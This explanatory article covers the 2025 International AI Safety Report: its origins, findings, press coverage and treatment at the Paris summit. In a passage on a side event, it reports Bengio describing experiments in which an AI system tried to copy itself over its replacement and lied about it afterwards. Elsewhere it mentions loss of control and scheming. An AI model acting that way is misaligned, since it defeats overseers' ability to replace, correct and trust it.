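# The Launch and Reception of the International AI Safety Report of January 2025

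## What was published on 29 January 2025, and what governments said

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reviews the scientific evidence on what advanced AI can do, what risks it carries and how people can reduce them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, chaired the 96 experts who contributed to it. They published it on 29 January 2025, twelve days before governments and AI companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, so that officials there would have a common account of the science.

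The project began at an earlier summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Governments there agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. The UK government set out the terms in *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement from the summit's second day. Bengio would chair, the UK would provide a secretariat, and a panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise. The writers would summarise existing research and produce no new material.

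In February 2024 British ministers presented the panel and renamed the project the International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety, which is why some early coverage uses a different title. The UK government's announcement, *International expertise to drive International AI Safety Report*, also planned two versions. The shorter one, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), came out in May 2024 for a summit in Seoul. The full version was due in the last quarter of 2024 but came out on 29 January 2025.

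British officials took the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, as a model for the report, and the launch announcements repeatedly compare the two. Like the IPCC, the International AI Safety Report relies on experts who read the published research, note where their colleagues agree and disagree, and leave policy to others. But government delegates to the IPCC approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, whereas nobody asked governments to approve Bengio's text.

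### The three questions and the findings

The report has a section on each of three questions: what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it brings, and what techniques exist for managing them. General-purpose AI here means AI, such as the models behind chatbots, that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The report excludes systems that do a single job, like screening job applicants, even though they can do serious harm. It also does not assess the benefits of AI, which it calls vast.

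The International AI Safety Report found that general-purpose AI had improved rapidly and had reached expert level on some tests of programming and scientific reasoning, while experts disagreed on whether further progress would be slow or extremely fast. Scams, sexual images made without the subject's consent, child sexual abuse material, biased or false output, and breaches of privacy were already well-established harms. Evidence was gradually growing for others, including large effects on jobs, AI-assisted hacking and AI-assisted biological attacks. One major company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". Experts disagreed most visibly about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system. Researchers broadly agreed that the systems of late 2024 lacked the capabilities for it, but some thought it implausible within several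 years and others thought it likely. Developers could test models and train them to behave more safely, but no method reliably prevented even overtly unsafe output.

The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations. The Bletchley terms ruled them out, and the introduction explains that policymakers have to decide how to weigh opportunities against risks and how cautious to be while the evidence is ambiguous. Research can inform those decisions but doesn't settle them. There was probably a diplomatic reason too, since the United States, China and the European Union could all nominate advisers to a report that didn't prescribe policy.

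The International AI Safety Report comes closest to policy advice in its discussion of the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early on thin evidence may adopt useless or unnecessary measures, but if they wait for strong evidence, a sudden jump in capabilities may leave them no time to prepare. The report notes that cheating with AI in schools and universities went from negligible to widespread within a year. It mentions early warning systems, and rules that require specific safeguards once certain evidence appears, as ways to ease the dilemma, but does not recommend that governments adopt them.

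### The Chair's note and the Key Updates

The report covers evidence published before 5 December 2024. Later that month OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shared early test results for a new model called o3, which did far better than any previous model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. Bengio therefore added a two-page Chair's note to the front of the report before publication. He wrote that on one test of abstract reasoning, o3 had achieved a breakthrough that many experts, himself included, had until recently thought out of reach.

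Developers had mostly improved their models by training them with more data and computing power. The note mattered because the o3 results suggested that they could also get large gains by letting a finished model use more computing power on each problem, a technique known as inference scaling. This is expensive, but Bengio added that researchers were bringing the cost down, as the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown with its R1 model. He concluded that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, and asked readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the risk assessments were finished. Footnotes to the key findings on recent capabilities, future progress and the evidence dilemma refer to the note.

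He could not tell them how far out of date the assessments were, because OpenAI had not released o3 and there was no public information about how it performed on open-ended, real-world work. In the note, he therefore warned of higher risk in several areas (cyberattacks, biological attacks, jobs, loss of control) without revising any estimates.

Bengio and a partly new team of writers filled some of that gap with two shorter reports in the autumn. In October 2025 Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the First Key Update, acknowledged at the start that a yearly publication could not keep pace with the field. They confirmed, as the note had suggested, that most of the year's biggest gains came from training models to reason step by step and giving them more computing power when they answer. The best models now solved over 60 per cent of a standard set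 of real software-engineering problems, up from about 40 per cent in late 2024. Leading models could complete, with a 50 per cent success rate, tasks that would take a human over two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier.

They also had evidence on the question the note had left open. Success rates on realistic workplace tasks were still low, and total employment and wages had barely changed. The outlook on biological risk had worsened, and several leading developers had released their newest models with extra safeguards as a precaution. In November, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report*, which addressed the report's third question, how companies, researchers and governments were trying to manage the risks.

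This fix was reasonable but slow. The first update came ten months after the cut-off for evidence, and until then a policymaker who wanted the report's view of the newest models had only the Chair's note. The writers again argued for more frequent publication in an opinion piece for the news site Transformer. *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Transformer's interview with the Chair, later quoted the piece.

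### Who spoke at the launch

The main launch announcement was the UK government's press release of 29 January, *First International AI Safety Report to inform discussions at AI Action Summit*. It contains statements from Bengio; Peter Kyle, the British technology secretary; and Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI. Both governments had a stake in the report, since the UK had commissioned it and France was about to host the summit.

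Bengio said that general-purpose AI had great potential but also carried significant risks that governments had to manage carefully, and he offered the report as a common basis for understanding them. Kyle spent most of his statement on economic growth and public services, but added that "safety must be baked in from the outset". Chappaz called safety a foundation for trust and adoption, and said the work should continue in the long term. In a joint foreword to the report, the two ministers said more bluntly that "there will be no adoption of this technology without safety". Neither minister promised to act on a specific finding, and both treated safety mainly as a condition for getting people to use AI, which is a narrower concern than the report's.

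*Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025), from Mila, the Montréal research institute that Bengio founded, repeats his statement and devotes more space to the risks, from cyberattacks to loss of control. Other governments published plainer notices. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2025* (2025) names Australia's panel member, lists the Australian organisations that contributed, and explains the three questions in everyday language. The page is helpful for the public but does not commit Australia to anything.

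The British press release lists the United States and China among the countries backing the report but quotes no official from either. The timing was awkward for the American government. Donald Trump had returned to office nine days earlier, and the writers had finished the text under the previous administration, with advice from the American panel member, Saif Khan of the Commerce Department.

Chinese comments before and after the launch were friendly but indirect. On 21 January, eight days before the report came out, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang called for international cooperation on AI safety in a speech at Davos, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. In Paris the following month, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, said that the report had "received much attention in China" (*Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance*). Her remark is better evidence of interest among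 Chinese experts than of a government position, since she no longer held that post.

### What the backing of 30 countries meant

The press release describes the report as "mandated by more than 30 countries", though joining committed a government to rather little. Governments agreed at Bletchley to support the report's development, and each could then nominate one person to the Expert Advisory Panel. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), panel members comment on drafts, and the Chair and secretariat try to bring them to agreement. If that fails, the Chair decides, and a member who still objects can ask for a footnote or an appendix recording the disagreement. Governments do not vote on the text or sign it, and the report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of any government that supported it.

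The UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, a July 2025 list of panel members, sets one expectation for nominees, that they "will share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". This is a task for the nominees themselves, who were often academics. China nominated Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, which shows that Beijing was willing to send an adviser, but not that the Chinese government accepts the chapter on loss of control or any other chapter.

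The launch documents disagree about the numbers, though most of the differences have simple explanations:

| Figure | Where it appears | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 96 experts | The report; Mila | Everyone named as a contributor: the Chair, 33 panel members, 30 writers (two of them in lead roles) and 32 senior advisers |
| 100 experts | UK press release and publication page | The same people, in round numbers |
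| 30 countries | The report | Countries with a panel member |
| "More than 30 countries" | UK press release | Correct only with the EU, the UN and the OECD, which bring the total to 33 |

The meaning of "30 countries" has also changed. The Bletchley statement lists 29 countries and the EU. New Zealand, which is not on that list, later joined the panel and brought the number of countries to 30. The announcements make a more serious error about who chose the experts. The British press release describes all 100 as "put forward by 30 countries", and Mila's announcement likewise says that governments and international bodies nominated all 96. They nominated only the 33 panel members, about a third of the total. Bengio appointed the writers and senior advisers, which gives the report a better claim to independence than the announcements make for it.

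The UK government's publication page, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, overstates the report's independence in claiming "no industry or government influence over the content". About a dozen panel members worked for ministries or government agencies, and they commented on drafts. British civil servants ran the secretariat, whose duties included coordinating edits after the panel's feedback. Fourteen companies reviewed the text, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu. In his foreword, Bengio thanked the industry and civil society reviewers for making the report more comprehensive, which means they influenced its content in the ordinary sense of the word. The report itself is more careful, stating that the writers had "full discretion" over the content. Companies and governments could make suggestions but had no veto.

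In January 2025 the UK committed to providing the secretariat until the participating countries agreed on a long-term international home for it. Bengio was to stay on as Chair for the rest of the year. A year later the secretariat was still at the same British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, with Mila as its partner.

### The United States steps back

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, published in February 2026, lists the countries that nominated panel members, and the United States is not among them. The summary on Bengio's website (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) puts the number of countries at 29. The report's own phrase, "over 30 countries and international organisations", is still accurate without the United States because it includes the EU, the UN and the OECD.

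A country missing from the list has not necessarily withdrawn its support. Australia and the Philippines were awaiting nominees in July 2025, and both are listed again in the 2026 edition. The new US administration at first kept its seat, and its nominee that July was Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer. But Bengio confirmed in February 2026 that the United States had declined to support the new edition. He said American officials had given feedback on earlier drafts but would not sign the final version.

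They gave no public reason, and the Commerce Department did not answer a journalist's request for one. The administration may have objected to something in the text. It may also have wanted nothing to do with another international project, in the same weeks that it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Other statements by American officials fit the second explanation somewhat better. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, led the US delegation to that month's AI summit in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) told the delegates, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and complained that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" held back competition and shut developing countries out of the AI economy.

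Kratsios did not mention the report, and his main objection applies poorly to it, because a literature review without recommendations does not govern anybody. His complaint about speculative risks applies better, because the second edition concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaves subjects such as bias and copyright to other bodies, including a new UN scientific panel. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reported in June that the administration still opposed frameworks from international bodies but was talking to allies and saw "potential benefits" in working with them on some issues.

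The American decision did not stop publication, since the rules had never required any government's consent. It also did not end American involvement. Researchers from Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon helped write the second edition, and its industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which is not on the 2025 list.

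## How the press reported it

Journalists had the full text from 29 January, and far more people probably read their stories than the 298-page report. Reporters who worked from the text mostly described a wide range of risks on which experts disagreed, while those who relied on Bengio's remarks mostly wrote about the race between American and Chinese AI companies, which worried him and was the news of the week.

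### What each outlet led with

The Associated Press article *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks, experts say*, published the same day as the report, opens with three dangers: widespread job losses, terrorism, and AI systems "running amok". All three are in the report, but the opening leaves out the report's reservations about them, so on its own it makes the report seem more frightening than it is. According to the report, many economists expect new jobs to offset some or all of the losses. Building a biological weapon still takes materials and laboratory skill that a chatbot cannot supply, and experts agreed that no AI system of the time could undermine human control. The article does report much of the doubt further down, including the dispute over jobs and Bengio's remark that "nobody has a crystal ball".

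Computer Weekly's *First international AI safety report published* stays closest to the text. It leads with the report's use in diplomacy and the uncertainty about many of the threats, then covers subjects that the news agencies skipped. These include the monitoring of logistics workers, the water and fossil fuels used to train models, and "ghost work", the mostly hidden and often insecure labour, much of it in low-income countries, on which AI developers rely. It also reports that 56 per cent of notable general-purpose models in 2023 were American. If anything, the article overstates the report's caution. It says the report drew no definitive conclusions about any of the risks, but the report calls several harms, including scams, well established.

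Other outlets chose angles to suit their readers. Jackson (2025) led with OpenAI's o3 model in *UK’s International AI Safety Report Shows Progress is at Breakneck Speed*, written for the technology site TechRepublic. Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*, written for people who work in compliance, emphasised the hopeful point that human decisions will shape the technology.

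The Irish site Silicon Republic interviewed Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's member of the Expert Advisory Panel, for *‘The stakes are high’* (2025). He said that Irish experts had objected to early drafts because they wanted the effects on human rights included, and that the British team had revised later versions to address this.

In Canada, *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks* (Hemmadi, 2025) began with a research programme at the country's new AI safety institute, which would fund up to six projects with as much as $100,000 each. One of its directors said it would try to answer some of the report's open questions. The subheading presented the programme's focus as a response to the report. This probably overstates the report's influence, because the government had launched the institute the previous November and the programme began taking applications the day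 after the report came out.

The Guardian, Sky News and Agence France-Presse (AFP) focused their stories on Bengio. The Guardian led with DeepSeek and the prospect of a closer race. A week later, Sky News published an interview with Bengio, who was in London to collect an engineering prize. Clarke (2025), *AI arms race 'risks amplifying the existential dangers of superintelligence'*, mentions the report only to introduce him. AFP put loss of control in its headline and a "frantic race" between technology companies in its first sentence.

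### DeepSeek and the closer race

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled the best American ones at a fraction of the price. Jackson cites an estimate from the journal Nature that an experiment costing over $370 with OpenAI's o1 would cost less than $10 with R1. In *DeepSeek's hidden warning for AI safety*, published in Time magazine, Perrigo (2025) recalled that the release stunned Wall Street and Silicon Valley. It also raised a political question, because a Chinese company had caught up despite US restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China.

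A long literature review is hard to turn into a news story, and DeepSeek gave reporters a way to do it. The connection was mostly coincidental, since DeepSeek's R1 model came out too late for the report to cover it anywhere but in the Chair's note. Bengio treated R1 in that note as a sign of falling costs, but he drew a different lesson from it in interviews.

Bengio told the Guardian that a company that believes it is far ahead of its competitor can take time to be careful and still expect to stay in front. If it believes they are level, it speeds up because any delay may lose it the lead, and it may pay less attention to safety. R1 suggested that American companies had a smaller lead than they had supposed, so Bengio expected them to take less care than before, even though nobody had learned anything reassuring about the risks.

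The argument depends on what companies believe about their lead, so one surprising release can change their behaviour even if the real gap has barely changed. Its weak point is that a company with a comfortable lead has room to be cautious but may choose not to be. Jackson recalls that OpenAI disbanded its superintelligence safety team in May 2024, eight months before R1, amid complaints that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI already had strong American competitors by then, so the episode hardly refutes Bengio, but it suggests that DeepSeek sped up an existing race rather than starting one. Bengio said much the same in Paris.

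Clarke also spoke to two people who were less worried. Yann LeCun, who shared the prize with Bengio and was then Meta's chief AI scientist, said DeepSeek had shown that innovation would move elsewhere if the United States closed itself off. Lord Vallance, the British science minister, thought it unlikely that any one company would dominate. Both were responding to a worry about monopoly, but Bengio was worried about close competition, and by his argument a field with many evenly matched companies is more dangerous.

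LeCun had a better objection, that large language models are not really intelligent and that no machine understands the physical world nearly as well as a house cat does. If he is right, companies could race for some time without building anything that people might lose control of. But even LeCun expected AI with some aspects of human-level intelligence within three to five years, which leaves little time to prepare.

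### Bengio's views and the report's

Bengio spoke to the Guardian in a personal capacity. This matters because the report's disclaimer covers the views of the Chair and the individual contributors as well as those of governments. His own views became harder to separate from the report's on 6 February, when he presented it at the École normale supérieure (ENS), a university in Paris, and gave his opinions in the same talk. AFP's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) covered the event. Its headline attributes the warning to the report, while the article attributes the fear to Bengio.

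| Subject | Bengio, to Sky News or at the ENS | The report |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Races lead to cutting corners on safety, and "it's unavoidable" | Competitive pressure "may" lead companies and governments to give risk management a lower priority |
| Regulation | Governments should regulate AI more heavily at the international level | No comment on which policies are appropriate |
| Extinction | Humanity could disappear within ten years | Some experts "give credence" to extinction as an outcome; no date |
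| Why people might lose control | Systems may act from "their own will to survive" | Systems may be designed to undermine control or do so through technical faults; terms such as "scheming" do not imply sentience |

Bengio's opinions are compatible with the report's findings but do not follow from them. Someone could accept everything in the report about loss of control and still think that a ten-year horizon is far too short or that heavier regulation is a mistake, and some contributors may well have thought so.

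AFP quotes Bengio as saying that "proof is steadily appearing" of additional risks such as biological attacks, whereas the report refers to "evidence" that is "gradually emerging". The difference may be partly due to translation, since the French word *preuve* can mean either "proof" or "evidence". If Bengio spoke French, as seems likely at a Paris university, he was probably repeating the report's key finding, and the English version made it sound more settled.

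### Two errors and a missing half-sentence

Free Malaysia Today ran AFP's story under a stock picture of a robot, with a caption stating that the report "pushed for tighter regulations" and more safety research. The article itself attributes both demands to Bengio. An editor in Malaysia probably wrote the caption, since the Standard in Kenya printed the AFP story with a different one and the shorter version in Turkey's Hürriyet Daily News doesn't have the Malaysian one either. The error seems to have come from shortening a sentence that began with "He called for", but it made a scientific review look like lobbying, which its sponsors had tried to avoid.

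The second error is in Jackson's TechRepublic article, which says o3 "was assessed as part of" the report. The report's writers tested no models, and the o3 results came too late for the main text. The supposed assessment was the Chair's note, in which Bengio summarised OpenAI's own test scores. The difference matters because an assessment by 96 independent experts would carry much more weight than a company's early results. *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents* (2025), in the Canadian publication Research Money, correctly credits the results to OpenAI and the comment to Bengio, and places both after the writing of the report.

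Jackson also described the findings in the note with more confidence than Bengio did. Bengio wrote that the o3 results suggest that more computing power for each problem "may help overcome previous limitations", while Jackson wrote in TechRepublic that the results "confirm" that more computing power will improve models. Similarly, the report mentions the potential for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, to operate outside anyone's control, but Jackson called this an "innate ability".

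Reporters had more trouble with biological weapons, partly because the evidence is mixed. In OpenAI's tests of o1, the model before o3, evaluators rated its plans for producing biological weapons above those of experts with a PhD 72 per cent of the time. The company concluded that o1 could help experts plan how to reproduce known threats. But it did not test whether the model helped novices, and the report notes that a novice with a good plan may still be unable to carry it out. The chapter summary says that new models can produce instructions that surpass the experts' plans, "though their practical utility for novices remains uncertain".

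Jackson quotes that sentence but stops just before "though". The omission changes the meaning, because most readers are alarmed by the thought of an amateur following the instructions. Computer Weekly keeps the doubt about novices. Elsewhere the report notes that better reasoning can aid research on pathogens and in other "dual-use" fields, which serve medicine as well as weapons. Jackson quotes the part about pathogens and adds "with the aim of creating biological weapons", which is not in the original.

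The Associated Press also kept one of the report's doubts but applied it to the wrong thing. According to its story, AI models can provide step-by-step plans, but it is "unclear how well they capture the practical challenges" of turning an agent into a weapon. In the report, "they" refers to simulated tests, which may not have been realistic, in which a model scored 100 per cent on mass production and 80 per cent on delivery. The story omitted these scores and implied that the plans might be impractical, so in this case the mistake made the finding sound milder.

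Hemmadi was the only one of these reporters to cite outside evidence, a literature review by Cohere for AI which concluded that language models posed no immediate biological risk. Cohere develops such models, so it has an interest in that conclusion. The International AI Safety Report and the review disagree less than they seem to, since the report calls the real-world effect of AI on weapons development unclear.

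### How far the stories travelled

Much of the coverage was copied from other outlets. AFP's story ran in Malaysia, Kenya and Turkey, and the Italian agency ANSA published a piece with the same phrase, "frantic race", in its first line. A local television station in Virginia carried the Associated Press story, and a British radio station carried Sky News's. A long list of websites can therefore represent the work of three or four reporters. The copies show that editors in many places expected the subject to interest people, but not how many people read the stories. Without a count of all the coverage, it is also impossible to tell whether this was a big story that week or a minor one compared with DeepSeek.

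Some coverage also confused the report's findings with Bengio's own views. *‘Godfather of AI’ warns ChatGPT maker OpenAI and other tech giants*, published by the Indian trade site Telecom Live, opens by citing a warning in "a new report by experts" that competition between technology companies may increase the malicious use of AI. This combines the report's chapters on misuse with Bengio's personal argument about DeepSeek, which was about developers neglecting safety, not about criminals.

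Reporters in France and China could work from official translations of the executive summary, Bengio's *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (2025) and *国际人工智能安全报告* (2025). How much they wrote is unclear. French coverage seems likely, because AFP is a French agency and Bengio presented the report in Paris days before the summit. There is less evidence of Chinese coverage. Fu Ying did not mention the press when she remarked on the attention the report received in China, and she may have meant researchers and officials.

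## What happened to the report at the Paris summit

Governments ordered the report at the Bletchley summit and expected to receive it at the Paris summit. In a 2024 post on his website, *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio announced that the final version would be presented in Paris. Two days after the report was published, Bello (2025), who led summit work at the campaign group Future of Life Institute, still expected this presentation. Bengio presented the report in Paris at least twice, but apparently never on the summit's main stage. The statement that governments issued at the end of the summit does not mention the report.

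### Where Bengio presented it

The French organisers spread the summit over six days. The French Presidency's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* sets aside 6 and 7 February for science and the weekend for culture. A large forum would meet on 10 February in the Grand Palais, an exhibition hall in central Paris, and heads of state and government would hold a plenary there on 11 February. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) also announced more than 100 events "in the margins" on the last day.

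Bengio first presented the report on 6 February at the ENS, in the talk that AFP covered. The next afternoon he was one of five plenary speakers at the official scientific conference, which the Institut Polytechnique de Paris hosted on its campus outside the city. The programme, Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *AI, Science and Society*, gives no titles for the plenary talks, so it is unclear whether he spoke about the report. The organisers' account, Institut Polytechnique de Paris' *Science Sheds Light on the Debate at the AI Action Summit* (2025), lists 94 speakers and more than 3,800 participants but mentions neither Bengio nor the report. It describes a consensus that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly all mental tasks, may never exist as classically defined. Bengio's report had described much more disagreement among experts about how far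 and how fast AI would progress.

John McDermid, a safety engineer at the University of York who had contributed to the report, attended a presentation. In *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, McDermid (2025) recalls that Bengio's biggest concern was the pace of change, which had been significant even since the writers finished the report. The discussion afterwards covered cyber-security and the concentration of power in a few organisations, and people generally agreed that effective regulation could help innovation. McDermid does not name the venue, so it may have been the ENS talk or another occasion.

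The last and best-documented presentation of the report took place on 11 February, at an invitation-only meeting held at a Paris law firm by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique, Microsoft and the business network Impact AI. The programme, Renaissance Numérique's *AI Evaluation & Learning from High-Stakes Industries & Technologies*, lists a ten-minute talk by Bengio at 5.45 p.m., hours after the leaders' plenary. According to *Towards a Global Cooperation Around AI Safety* (van de Blankevoort, 2025), Bengio told the audience that the report had no political aim, then described experiments in which an AI system learned that its developers would replace it, tried to copy itself over the new version and lied about it afterwards. He also argued that companies would invest more in safety if they faced legal liability, which is his own view, not a finding of the report.

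The audience was small but well placed to use the report. Denise Wong of Singapore's AI Safety Institute called it a first step towards a global consensus on testing AI and reducing its risks, and Audrey Plonk of the OECD said her organisation would keep contributing to future editions.

### The "back room" and the official programme

Several commentators writing soon after the summit thought the organisers had hidden the report away. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, wrote in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, that the organisers had relegated discussion of the report to "a back room". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* uses the same phrase, preceded by "quite literally". Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet of the French non-profit SaferAI wrote in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety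 Winter* that the summit had "sidelined" the report's scientists. Wildeford complained in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit* that the summit had pushed the report into "one of many side events".

The four accounts agree on the main point, but none specifies a room, time or session. All four writers wanted the summit to focus on AI safety and were disappointed that it didn't. They may also be describing different occasions. Ó hÉigeartaigh says companies presented their safety plans "offsite", in hotels. He mentions the back room separately, so by that he may mean a session inside the Grand Palais. Transformer treats the back room and the side event as the same.

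A more sympathetic observer of the summit also thought the safety report did not fit in. *AI Action Summit report*, a summary on the website of the UN technology programme AI for Good, calls the safety report "somewhat out of kilter" with a summit that "looked to tools not rules". The contrast is unfair, because the safety report proposes no rules.

Accounts of the main stage suggest that the report was at best a minor item at the summit, though it may have had a slot, since the published outlines of the official programme list days and themes but not every session. *'Engine of inequality': delegates discuss AI's global impact at Paris summit* (Milmo, 2025), in the Guardian, reported that the opening speakers on 10 February dwelt on the environment and inequality, and that the organisers had played down safety on the agenda. Maddyness' *Everything you need to know about the AI Action Summit*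 (2025) lists President Emmanuel Macron as closing the day at 5.30 p.m. *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025) celebrated €109 billion of private investment and promised faster permits for data centres, but did not mention the report.

But Ó hÉigeartaigh overstates things when he writes that the organisers "excised" discussion of risk. McDermid, who contributed to the report, spoke about a closely related subject in the main venue, the Grand Palais. He sat on a panel about trust, governance and industry commitments with a Japanese vice-minister and a research head from the AI company Cohere, although by his account the panel reached no firm conclusions.

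The UK government's publication page for Bengio and colleagues' report states that it "was presented at the AI Action Summit". This is true if the summit includes the whole week from 6 to 11 February, as it does in much of the French publicity, but there is no good evidence that the report was presented during the two days in the Grand Palais. Peter Kyle's wording was more careful on the day of publication. Kyle (2025) told a parliamentary committee by letter that the interim report had come out "for discussion at" the Seoul summit, but that the full report was coming out "in advance of" the one in Paris.

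The organisers knew about the work. In the French Presidency's press kit, they credit the Bletchley summit with starting an effort to establish "a solid scientific consensus" on AI, and argue that it is time for technical solutions and common standards. They seem to have regarded the science as a first stage that others had already completed. This view would explain the report's low profile even if the organisers were not hostile to it, but the view was premature, because the scientists had not reached a consensus on several of the most important questions.

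Critics also saw hostility in remarks by Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit. Both Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer write that she dismissed existential risk, the risk that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its future, as "science fiction". China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025) quotes her as saying something milder at the opening, that it was time to "move from science fiction to the real world of application of AI". That could be a call to talk about practical uses, and she had used a similar phrase about making AI less mysterious in the press kit.

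The critics had some reason to read more into it. Before the summit, Transformer's *Leaked* had reported that Bouverot called catastrophic risks science fiction and saw "no evidence" for them. If she meant all catastrophic risks, her claim contradicts the report, which found growing evidence that AI could assist biological attacks. Her claim is easier to defend if she meant only loss of control, since the experts agreed that existing systems were not capable of causing it.

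### Bengio and Fu Ying

The report was discussed most publicly at a side event run by the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank. Bengio shared a panel on the science of AI safety with Alondra Nelson, an American social scientist, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister now at Tsinghua University. Fu dates her remarks to 10 February, while the BBC says the panel took place before the summit opened that day.

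The two accounts differ in tone. In the BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel*, Fu pokes fun at the report in front of its Chair. She thanks him for a "very, very long" document, says the Chinese translation runs to about 400 pages, and admits she has not finished it. Fu's own account leaves out the jokes. She recalls a lively discussion and says the report attracted much attention in China. She singles out as thought-provoking its closing argument that the decisions of societies and governments will determine which path AI takes.

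Both accounts are probably accurate, since a diplomat can tease an author about the length of his work and also praise it. Her joke is some evidence for the praise, because the official Chinese translation covers only the executive summary. If she had 400 pages in front of her, someone had taken the trouble to translate the rest. The AI for Good summary says only that she suggested "TL:DR" ("too long, didn't read"), which makes her sound more dismissive than she does in either account.

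Fu and Bengio disagreed mainly about open-source AI, which developers publish for others to download, inspect and modify. Fu argued that openness lets more people find and repair faults, and that the secrecy of the big American companies "makes people nervous". Bengio replied that openness also lets criminals misuse the technology. He conceded that problems were easier to spot in DeepSeek's model, which anyone could download, than in ChatGPT.

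They agreed that openness helps people find faults but disagreed on whether this outweighs the danger of misuse. Once a fault is found, a hospital or a bank will install a corrected version, but a criminal has no reason to, and a developer cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded. Fu's argument therefore works better for accidents than for deliberate misuse. Fu (2025) repeated the argument eleven days later in *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference*, granting that open source carries risks but saying that the opacity of some large companies worried her more. She also noted that Chinese companies mostly favour open source, which gives China a commercial interest in the argument.

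### The Paris statement

On 11 February, 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the Paris statement. The signatories include France, China, India and most of the other countries that had nominated someone to the Expert Advisory Panel. In the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, the signatories promise to make AI more accessible and sustainable, and announce a platform for AI in the public interest and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

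The signatories give safety one short paragraph. They commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing international cooperation on AI safety, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing the risks to "information integrity" and working on transparency. They do not mention the report, although it was one of the main products of the Bletchley summit. They also do not mention AI-assisted biological attacks or loss of control.

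Governments are unlikely to have read the report and ignored it, because the summit statement was almost finished a day after the report came out. Transformer published a leaked draft dated 30 January, and Reuters saw a version with the same date, according to Arab News' *Paris AI summit pits innovation ambitions against job loss fears*. The final text is almost the same. EU governments received a slightly different version the following week and approved it unanimously by the evening of 6 February, according to Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). The text they approved is in Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

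| Passage | Draft of 30 January | Text approved by the EU | Final statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraph on safety | One paragraph, no mention of the report | Same | Same |
| Existing work on AI governance | Takes note of discussions in international forums | Refers to a "mapping" of existing areas of governance | Same as 30 January |
| Civil uses of AI only | No such limit | Stated in a footnote | No such limit |
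| UN scientific panel | Reaffirmed | Reaffirmed | Reaffirmed |

The statement's drafters could have acknowledged the report without reading the final version, though nobody could have absorbed 298 pages and rewritten an international statement in a day. The interim report had been out for eight months, panel members in about 30 countries had commented on drafts, and France's AI minister had co-signed the foreword. The drafters also had time to add a sentence after 30 January, and the statement mentioned a UNESCO recommendation, an African Union strategy and a forthcoming summit in Kigali.

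The omission therefore looks like a choice, or at least like a lack of interest in promoting the report. It means the signatories did not collectively endorse the report or commit to acting on its findings. We cannot infer from it whether their officials read the report or used it at home, or who decided to leave it out. The French hosts may have wanted a statement about opportunities, or some governments may have preferred to refer only to UN bodies, in which every country has a voice.

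American pressure is another possible explanation. Ó hÉigeartaigh recounts a Times story, published during the summit, that the United States had insisted on a statement that did not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text met only the first of these reported demands, since it still has passages on AI's energy use and on the UN. The draft of 30 January, ten days after Trump took office, had already left out existential risk. It seems more likely that the French draft happened to suit the Americans on this point than that they dictated it.

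### Why Britain and the United States did not sign

The two countries with the strongest government expertise in testing advanced AI both refused to sign the summit statement. A British minister gave her government's reasons that July in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). She wrote that the UK agreed with much of the statement and had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cyber-security. But it felt that this one lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions about national security.

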